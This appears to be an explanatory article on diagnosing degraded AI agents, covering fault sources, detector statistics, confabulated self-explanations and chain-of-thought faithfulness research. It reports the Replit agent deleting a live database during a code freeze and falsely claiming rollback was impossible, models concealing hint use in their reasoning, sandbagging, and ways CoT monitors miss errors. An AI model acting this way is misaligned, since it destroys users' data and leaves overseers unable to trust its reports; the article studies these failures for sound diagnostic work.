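# Diagnosing degradation in AI agents without trusting their self-reports

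## What degradation is and what it takes to diagnose it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. It might search the web, edit a file or query a customer database. It then receives the result as text and chooses the next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. An agent degrades when it gets worse at its work. This can happen because its operator compressed the model to save memory, an update introduced a bug, an early mistake remains in the conversation, or a web service the agent relies on changed its address. Diagnosing degradation means finding out whether such a problem has occurred and, if so, where. The easiest method is to ask the agent, but the answer comes from the same system that may be degraded, so engineers and researchers also measure agents from outside.

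### What an agent consists of

A model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Serving software runs the model on specialised chips. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To compute the probabilities, the model first computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Unlike the weights, activations vary with the text, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them.

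At each step, the model has only its weights and its context, which is the text it receives at that step. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) lists what production systems put into that text, including conversation history, retrieved documents, stored memory, tool outputs, system instructions and messages from other agents. Tools are outside programs the agent can call. Memory is text that the system saves outside the model and puts back into the context later. Some agents also keep a library of skills, which are written procedures for recurring jobs such as deploying a web service. Hafez and colleagues point out that a pipeline can drop, shorten or misdirect something the next response needed while every component still reports success.

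### Four places where a fault can sit

Degradation is a fall in how well an agent performs a fixed kind of task, measured against a reference state in which it worked properly. The reference might be the same model before compression, the same service last month, or the same agent with a clean conversation history. The faults that cause it are in the serving software, the weights, the context or the agent's environment.

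A serving fault degrades a model's output without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case from August 2025, when a change to the company's sampling code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes made the software discard the most probable token before choosing one.

Weights can degrade when someone changes them. The most common change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits (typically 8 or 4 instead of 16) to save memory, but can lower quality. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found most 8-bit models within 2.5% of full-precision accuracy, while losses at 4 bits depended heavily on the method and the task. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, can harm a model's behavior outside the task it was trained on. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained on insecure code for 40 steps gave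 misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while models stopped at step 8 had already learned the coding task and stayed aligned. Testing only the coding task would not have revealed the problem at step 40.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) provides the clearest example of a context fault. Serval had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, process a ledger one record at a time and start each answer with a running count. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message opened with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. The weights and the server were the same throughout.

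*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) showed that past errors can make a model more likely to make new ones, besides leaving it with wrong numbers to carry forward. Models were given a dictionary of words and values and kept a running sum, and the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of past answers was wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models became at turn 100, although that turn was no harder than any other. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free history, because the conversation was long. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect of planted errors. The effect may still matter in practice. The researchers reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks by hand and judged that roughly 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this pattern, though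 they acknowledge that judging whether a single step is correct is subjective on such tasks.

Faults in an agent's surroundings can make it fail without any change to the agent itself. A skill can be correct when someone writes it and fail a year later because something it depends on has changed. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes into eight types: changed web addresses, version bumps, configuration changes, migrated programming interfaces, deprecated features, altered data schemas, new authentication methods and dependency updates. An agent that faithfully follows the old procedure will then do the wrong thing, even though nothing is wrong with its weights.

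Nobody has a proper count of how common each kind of degradation is. The closest is *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), which examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. The largest group, 155 faults, lay in infrastructure such as software dependencies and error handling, and dependency drift accounted for 21.9% of root causes. The sample came from bug reports and code fixes, where damaged weights rarely show up, but the results do support checking the infrastructure before suspecting the model.

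The four locations can also overlap. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) classifies mishandled context as a type of software bug. The 2026 incident described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* included such a bug, in which a coding tool's code damaged the model's context by repeatedly deleting its earlier reasoning.

### What does not count as degradation

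An agent's score can change between runs by chance. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service tasks, with 456 episodes per run. Repeating one run with nothing changed shifted the mean score by about 1.5 points, which is within the range expected from chance. For example, one agent, Gemma-4-31B, solved 66.7% of its telecom episodes. If episodes were independent, that figure would have a standard error of √(0.667 × 0.333 / 456), or 2.2 points, and the difference between two such runs would have a standard error of 3.1 points. Independence is a rough assumption, since the episodes were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, but a two-point drop on a test of this size is still not enough to show degradation.

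An agent's success rate can fall because its jobs get harder. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error ruins the job. It completes a job of *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. At *p* = 0.99, that is 61% for a 50-step job and 37% for a 100-step job. If customers switch from the shorter jobs to the longer ones, the success rate falls by 24 points, though nothing in the agent needs repair. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the job length at which success drops to a level *s*, *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps. The definition correctly excludes this case from degradation because it holds the kind of task fixed, and the agent would still do last month's jobs as well as before. It also distinguishes this agent from Serval's, whose performance fell although its steps were no harder.

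Suppose the operator replaces the model with a different but equally good one. The wording, the order in which the agent tries things and the statistics of its output all change. By the definition this is not degradation, because performance on the task has not fallen, but any monitor that detects change will raise an alarm. Quantization produces real examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of 4-bit coding agents, points out that final accuracy can hold while the agent's route to a solution, its tool use and the way its runs fail all change. On data-engineering tasks, *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) could not distinguish 16-bit from 4-bit versions of three Qwen models by accuracy, though it left open whether 4 bits hurt some ability that those tasks do not test.

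That reservation matters because "equally good" depends on the task. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) cites a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that scores 96.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original. On DeepSWE, a set of software jobs that take about 150 tool calls each, the same file solves only 63% as many tasks as the original. Versions with the same number of bits can also perform differently. Kim's own 3-bit version, which he tuned on text from agent sessions, solved 47 DeepSWE tasks to the original's 44, with one attempt per task.

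It also depends on how forgiving the task is. When Jang and colleagues quantized Gemma-4-31B to 4 bits, its telecom score went from 66.7% to 65.4%, which is noise. Meanwhile the share of its tool calls that named a tool outside its list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per episode, and the agent usually recovered. When the researchers counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. So was the 4-bit agent degraded? For a job that tolerates ten errors, no; for one that tolerates two, clearly yes. Anyone who claims that an agent is healthy owes the reader the task and the tolerance. (Most of the other models they tested showed no significant rise in such errors, so quantization does not always do this.)

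Deliberate deception is the hardest thing to distinguish from degradation, since an agent that underperforms on purpose produces the same falling score as one that cannot do better. The two have different causes and need different remedies. A model's aims can also change at the same time as it loses ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore reports capability separately from eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and pairs each harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one so that the general effects of retraining are not mistaken for bad intent. A false statement from a faulty agent is weak evidence of a lie, because the agent may have had no access to the truth about itself.

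### Detection, localisation and failure prediction

"Is the agent all right?" combines several questions that need different evidence. Detection is determining whether the agent is worse than its reference, which usually takes many runs. Localisation is finding where the fault is. Failure prediction is estimating whether the current run will go wrong.

A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. The full-precision Gemma agent was in its reference state by definition, yet it failed a third of its telecom episodes. A tool that predicted those failures would be useful, but it would not show whether an agent had degraded. Conversely, the doubled rate of bad tool calls is solid evidence that quantization harmed the agent, but the agent recovered from most of them, so a single bad call is weak evidence that the episode will fail.

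Faults are hard to localise because one wrong step can set off others, as *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes, and the symptom someone notices may be far from the cause. But localisation helps with repair. When Fan and colleagues told a language model only that a skill was stale, its repairs succeeded in 10% of cases. Success rose to 60% when they described what had changed, and to 78% when they pointed to the broken assumption and the line that contained it, though the sample was too small to show that this extra precision helped. Repair remained weak where a procedure needed rebuilding, and the model handled none of the three authentication changes correctly.

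### How to score a test

Fan and colleagues also report counts for the two numbers by which to judge any detector. Their monitor, SkillGuard, first collects every version number, web address and setting in a skill. A language model then separates those the skill depends on from incidental ones, such as a version number in a comment. SkillGuard checks only the dependencies against package registries and live web addresses. Checks without this filter raised false alarms in 40% of cases, while SkillGuard raised none in 599 test cases, built from 49 skills, in which nothing had changed or only harmless details had. The results were less clear-cut in a live trial on 49 real skills, with the right answers fixed beforehand.

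| | Skill had drifted | Skill was current | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard flagged it | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| SkillGuard passed it | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 22 | 27 | 49 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty cases that a test flags, here 12 of 22, or 55%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that it flags, here 2 of 27, or 7%. With so few skills both are loose estimates; 95% intervals run from about 35% to 73% and from 2% to 23%. (Reviewers later decided that the two false alarms were real drift after all, but Fan and colleagues kept the original count.)

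Of the 14 flags, 12 were correct (86%), but that figure holds only where nearly half the skills are stale, as they were here. In a library where 2% were stale, a test with the same two rates would flag about 84 skills in every thousand, and only 11 of those flags would be correct.

SkillGuard outputs a yes or no. Many other tests output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also flags more healthy cases. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises such a test without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the test scores a random faulty case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three faulty runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three healthy runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the faulty run has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, which gives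 an AUROC of 0.78. AUROC is more useful for comparing tests than for running one, because two tests with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of faults at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and an operator with thousands of healthy runs a day may be unable to handle a higher rate.

The evidence used in such a test comes from the agent's self-reports and from outside measurements. A self-report is anything the agent says about its own state, performance, reasons or past actions. Outside observers can compare the agent's answers with each other, give it tasks with known solutions, track the statistics of its output or read its activations.

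## Confabulated explanations

Confabulation is giving a fluent, plausible account of one's own state or reasons without basing it on observation of them and without intending to deceive. An agent that has just failed will nearly always give a reason when asked, and the reason will usually read well, but that doesn't mean it came from examining the failure.

### Lies, errors and confabulations

Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, but the log contains no test run. If the agent has the information that it ran nothing and writes the opposite, it is lying. Anthropic uses the word this way in its work on lie detection, where a lying model generates statements it believes to be false. If the agent has no usable record of what it did, and writes the sentence because reports on finished coding jobs usually contain one like it, it is confabulating. The log looks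 the same in both cases. Better questioning might get the truth out of a lying agent, but not out of a confabulating one, because it has no record of what happened.

A factual error about the world can be checked against an outside source. For example, when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Anyone can confirm the mistake from the paper's title page, but there is no similar document for checking a claim about why a model chose its answer.

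Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is a separate problem from an explanation it writes afterwards. The reasoning is in the model's context when it computes the answer, so it can influence the answer, which a later explanation cannot do. It can still leave things out. Researchers have planted hints in test questions and found models using a hint that their written reasoning never mentioned.

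A confabulation can also happen to be true. Someone who guesses correctly at their own motives has still guessed.

### How people misreport their own reasons

Much of the evidence that shaped the idea of confabulation comes from healthy people making ordinary choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed earlier psychology experiments and added several small ones. In one, interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

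In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs raised the share of target answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students replied that it was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students had noticed anything, because for some words far more people claimed to have been influenced than could have been.

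A similar pattern appeared in a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When someone got stuck, he casually brushed against a cord and set it moving. Most then realized within 45 seconds that they could tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Maier also used a decoy hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had established didn't help. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint credited the decoy and denied that the real one had helped.

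Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who are asked what caused their response work out what would plausibly have caused it, rather than remembering the process. Much of their sense of what is plausible comes from their culture. This also explains why people sometimes report influences that didn't affect them. When a power saw ran in the hallway during a film, 55% of the students watching said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect.

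These experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have tipped a choice that depended mostly on another factor, in which case a shopper who named that factor was not wrong. And the experiments show only that whatever access people have to their own reasoning was too weak to give accurate answers seconds or minutes later, not that people can never observe it. Other psychologists, including Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, later defended verbal reports as valuable when combined with other data.

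Split-brain patients are a clearer case, because the experimenter knows what the speaking half of the brain could not have seen. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one such patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. He then chose matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snow scene, but the left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. He explained without hesitation that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

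Anosognosia is a different failure, in which a patient does not recognise an impairment that brain damage has caused. Someone with a paralysed arm may insist that the arm works. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) borrows the term for compressed models that fail to report their own compression. The paper cites rehabilitation studies in which patients watched video recordings of their own impaired behaviour. Watching could improve their awareness of the deficit by giving them outside evidence, of the kind an observer would use.

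The shoppers had no impairment. Since healthy people also invent reasons, an invented reason is not in itself a sign of impairment, and an agent that explains its actions badly may be working perfectly well.

### How a language model produces an explanation

A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, one probable token at a time. Its training text contains many examples of people explaining their behaviour, so its likely reply to "why did you do that?" is something a person might say. Lindsey (2026) makes the same point about introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, noting that the training data includes demonstrations of introspection, so a model can imitate it without introspecting. A model does have some access to its earlier computation, because it can draw on its activations from earlier tokens when computing a new one. But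 it can also produce a plausible explanation without using them.

Researchers have caught the mismatch in a sum small enough to trace. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and followed the features (recognisable patterns in its activations) that led to the answer, 95. Two paths ran in parallel:

- The rough path took something near 36 and something near 60 and produced "the sum is near 92".
- The exact path looked only at the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, which the model had apparently memorised like a line in an addition table.

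The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the two paths gives the right answer. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the trace shows a different one. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same features.

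Separate evidence indicates that these features affect the model's output. The 6-plus-9 feature also helped the model complete a journal citation, where the volume number ended in 6 and the model had to predict the last digit of the year. When the researchers replaced it with a 9-plus-9 feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The tracing method captures only part of what a model computes, so it can't rule out a faint carrying step, but its results don't support Haiku's account.

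The mismatch is less strange given how Haiku learned the two abilities. Training rewarded correct predictions, so Haiku learned to add by whatever internal method worked. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and nothing in training required its explanations to match that method.

Suppose Haiku developed a fault and began to answer 85. Its account of how it adds would imply that it forgot to carry the 1, and an engineer who believed this would look for a broken carrying step. But in the traced mechanism, the last digit is correct and the estimate of the sum's rough size is too low. The explanation would send the engineer to the wrong part of the model because it sounds like the usual way to get 85.

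An agent can see its past actions only if the software has kept a record of them in the context. The 2026 Claude Code bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. An agent with this bug might still see that it had edited a file, but it would have to infer why, and its inference would look just like a recollection.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software on request, deleted a live database containing software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's real data. It did so during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and admitted that it had "panicked" and disregarded an instruction to show all changes before making them.

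When Lemkin wanted to get the data back, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database, according to his posts as reproduced by LatestLY. He later wrote that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known what options existed. The answer was easy to check against Replit's quick-start documentation, where The Stack found a promise that a rollback would reverse database changes along with everything else.

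The agent made two false claims in its answer. It said that rollback could not restore a database, which was a factual error about a product and contradicted the documentation. It also said that it had destroyed every version, but the recovery showed that this account of its own actions was false. Someone who believed either claim would have given up on recovering the data.

The agent's claim that it panicked is harder to check, because neither the documentation nor the recovery provides evidence about it. A remorseful employee might say the same thing, and in Nisbett and Wilson's terms it is a culturally supplied explanation that fits the occasion. An engineer who accepted it might have tried to reword the agent's instructions to keep it calm. Replit announced fixes that limit the damage whatever the cause was: separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback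 system and building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The press accounts are based on Lemkin's screenshots and posts, which aren't enough to determine whether the agent lied or confabulated. Confabulation seems the simpler explanation, because a confession of total loss suited the tone of the conversation and the agent could write one without knowing anything about the backups.

### Telling a correct guess from an observation

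An agent that blames a failed tool call for its own failure may well be right. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people are often right about themselves too, but argue that this is because their causal theories happen to fit. If a stranger hits you and you say that this is why you dislike him, you are correct, but anyone who had only heard the story could have given the same explanation. A correct report is therefore not enough to show that its author observed anything.

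Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment. Women read a long application file for a job as a crisis counsellor and judged the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers then said how much each detail had influenced each judgment. Observers who never saw a file said how such details would influence them. The researchers measured the true effects by comparing judgments of files with and without each detail. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement across the five details and 0 means none.

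| Judgment | Readers' reports vs true effects | Readers' reports vs observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Each correlation rests on only five details, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the pattern is clear. Readers were very accurate about intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, but observers who had read nothing were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three judgments the readers did poorly, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description of the situation.

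The same comparison would work for agents. An evaluator could plant a known fault, as Serval did with its ledger, ask the agent what went wrong, and put the same question to a comparable model that has only the transcript. If the second model does as well, the agent's account adds nothing that a reader couldn't get from the transcript. Both should do well when the cause is visible and familiar, such as an error message from a tool, but poorly on something like Anthropic's sampling bug, which put no message in the context and which few people would suspect of causing a bad answer.

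Lindsey tests self-reports more directly, by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report changes too. A report can be accurate without being grounded in self-inspection. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because training taught it to say so. Lindsey also excludes cases where a model could have inferred its state by reading its own earlier output.

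One of his experiments meets both conditions. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, as if the model had written it. The model's next response called the word an accident. He then ran the conversation again, but added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations at a point before the inserted word. This time the response accepted the word as intended. The text before the response was the same both times, so an outside reader would have had no basis for answering differently. The model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations.

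It was also wrong, since Lindsey had inserted the word in both runs. A report can draw on a real internal state and still be misleading. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", says it usually fails, and warns that even a correct report may include invented details. The test also requires control over a model's activations, which an operator who rents a model over the internet usually lacks. Such an operator will have to rely on the comparison against an outside observer.

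## Chain of thought as a record of what went wrong

Many agents run on models that write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought or trace, looks like an ordinary program's log file, so it is an obvious place to look when a run fails. It can also influence the answer, unlike an explanation made up afterwards. Many researchers take it at face value. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

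A program's log is reliable because a programmer puts the line "connection failed" in a part of the code that runs only when the connection fails. A model may write the same words because there is an error message in its context, but nothing guarantees that it will write them only in that case.

### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

Faithfulness is how closely a chain of thought matches the process that produced the answer. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the chain of thought. Monitorability is how well an observer can use it to detect or predict what the model does. A chain of thought can be legible without being faithful, and an observer can miss an error in one that is both.

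Legibility is the easiest to measure. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model score traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer. On hard questions, all five models averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. But they scored only traces that led to correct answers, because hard tasks can confuse a model and they wanted to measure how open its reasoning was rather than how capable it was. An engineer investigating a fault has to read the traces that led to wrong answers, which the study left out. Mistaken reasoning also gets full marks for legibility if a reader can follow it.

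How well a chain of thought can be monitored depends on who reads it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find security flaws in code, then had a jury of three other language models grade the analyses. The jury saw the code, reasoning, final answer and reference answer, but labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. On the analyses from one of the three tested models, the jury's grades matched the human grades 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time.

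In one case, the model claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in the C language, would make a program reserve too little memory. This is wrong, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The jury accepted the claim, while two human reviewers rejected it. When Li and colleagues made the jury demand quoted evidence for each step, it judged almost no analysis correct. The mistake was already visible in the trace, so a more faithful trace would not have helped this jury.

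Faithfulness is the hardest to measure because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation. Researchers instead look for cases where they know something about what caused an answer, then check whether the trace includes it.

### Hint experiments

The best-known test adds a biasing feature to the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the biasing features in that study shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them.

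Chen and colleagues extended the test to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six types of hint on multiple-choice questions. Young repeated the design on 12 open-weight models, whose weights are public, as follows:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
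3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, count the hint as having influenced the model.
4. In those cases only, ask another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint and depends on it.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influences that a model's reasoning acknowledges. Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. They also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting hints, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In Young's study, hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to model size.

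The type of hint also made a difference. Young's results for the five hints that added text to the prompt were:

| Hint | What the model read | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags containing an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
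| Unauthorised access | This option comes from a leaked answer key | 79.4% |

The consistency hint is the closest to a real fault in an agent. It is a false record of the model's own earlier answer, much like the wrong count that Serval planted in its ledger. The models acknowledged this influence less than any other.

These percentages also depend on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the original study but 74.8% in Young's, a difference Young attributes to plainer hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (2026), a rerun on thirty models by an automated research system from Redwood Research, also couldn't reproduce the original R1 figures. R1's score came close to the original when Claude 3 Opus judged the transcripts, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found much more acknowledgement in the same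 transcripts.

Young compared two methods of judging faithfulness on his own data. For the sycophancy hint, a method that counted a trace as faithful if it contained a phrase such as "the professor believes" rated 97.3% of traces faithful. A method that required the reasoning to depend on the hint rated 53.9% faithful. This suggests that many traces mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. Someone searching a trace for a suspected cause of an error could make the same mistake by treating any mention of it as evidence that it was the cause.

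Which text the operator reads also matters. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases where a model had followed a hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Keyword searches are crude, since a word like "consistent" can appear for other reasons, but an operator who keeps only the final answers will clearly lose much of this evidence. Several recent commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can remove hesitation and backtracking that would help a reader judge the model's confidence.

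### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Hint experiments are artificial, and a model might reason more faithfully when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested this without using hints. Models were asked pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where the correct answer to one was Yes and to the other No.

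For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In one example, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader might accept either argument alone and would see the problem only by comparing them.

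A model can contradict itself by chance, so the researchers set strict criteria. They ran each question ten times and counted a pair as unfaithful only if three things were true:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- It leaned towards Yes or No across all similar questions.
- The question it did worse on was one where this lean pointed to the wrong answer.

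Of 4,834 pairs, 13.5% met these criteria for GPT-4o-mini and 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rate was much lower for models that reason at length, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But with a larger reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes invented grounds for answering questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards an answer first and then write reasons for it. They found signs of this lean in the models' activations before the reasoning began. But they acknowledge that rewording a question may instead change which facts a model recalls, and that the model may then reason honestly from those facts. They haven't settled whether the lean or the recalled facts come first. Either way, someone reading a single trace has the same problem, because the trace contains no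 sign that the model would have argued the opposite if the question had been worded differently.

### How important a step looks

Even when the reasoning does affect the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which step was decisive. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting a model partway through its reasoning. They let it continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The difference is the step's advantage:

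advantage = (chance of the original answer after the step) − (chance before it)

In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to consider whether it had made a mistake, in two sentences that look equally important on the page. In the first, it suspected the problem setup in general, and its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. In the second, it suspected the coordinates of a particular point and found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

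When the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered maths problems, only 1.8% of its steps were decisive, meaning that they clearly changed the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Language models asked to pick out these steps from the text did better than random guessing, but the best scored only a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

Models trained specifically for the job did better, and they seem more useful for finding faults than for interpreting successes. In incorrect answers, 55–60% of the steps these models ranked highest were decisive, about as many as the measurement noise allowed, compared with only 8–16% in correct answers. Part of the reason may be that small models often go wrong at the end, when they state an answer that their reasoning doesn't support, which is easy to spot.

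An engineer who can restart an agent's model can also measure a failed run directly by looking for the step where the wrong answer became likely. This takes many extra runs, but it doesn't depend on how convincing the chain of thought is.

### What a trace can hide in a degraded agent

A trace can omit the fault. Hint experiments make the cause easy to report, because it is a sentence the model can read in its context, but models still often leave it out. Damaged weights or a bug in the serving software put no such sentence in the context.

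A chain of thought can also rationalise a wrong result. If damage to its weights made a monitoring agent lean towards reporting that all is well, its trace for each alert might list sensible reasons for ignoring that alert, as Gemini's did for each answer about the river. In another of Du and colleagues' experiments, 58% of a model's responses to questions about moral dilemmas contained at least one decisive step, meaning one that made much difference to the answer. This fell to 15% when the researchers added a hint about which answer an expert preferred.

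Sound reasoning from a corrupted starting value is harder to catch, because there is no bad step to find. Suppose a stock-keeping agent must reorder an item when fewer than 300 units remain. The warehouse holds 408, but an earlier step swapped two digits and saved 480 to the agent's memory. Orders arrive for 35, 60 and 45 units. The agent writes:

- The orders total 140 units.
- 480 − 140 = 340 units remain.
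- 340 is more than 300, so there is no need to reorder.

The true remainder is 408 − 140 = 268, so the agent should have reordered. Its reasoning is legible and could be faithful, and a reviewer who checks each line will find no mistake. But the trace contains 480, and comparing that figure with the warehouse database would expose the error. The trace is useful here as a list of inputs to check against outside records. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a model's activations, might also detect a corrupted context that the reasoning doesn't mention.

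### When reasoning has to appear in the trace

The best argument for trusting traces is that models can't do some hard tasks without them. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the important steps should appear in the text. On this view, hint experiments overstate how unreliable traces are, because a model can follow a hint like "the answer is C" without writing out any reasoning.

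METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. According to METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report*, when a model needed chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the model's reasoning that it was using one.

*CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated a similar experiment, first run on Gemini models, with 11 models from six families. Some hints gave the answer directly. Others required a calculation, such as finding the letter for (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C.

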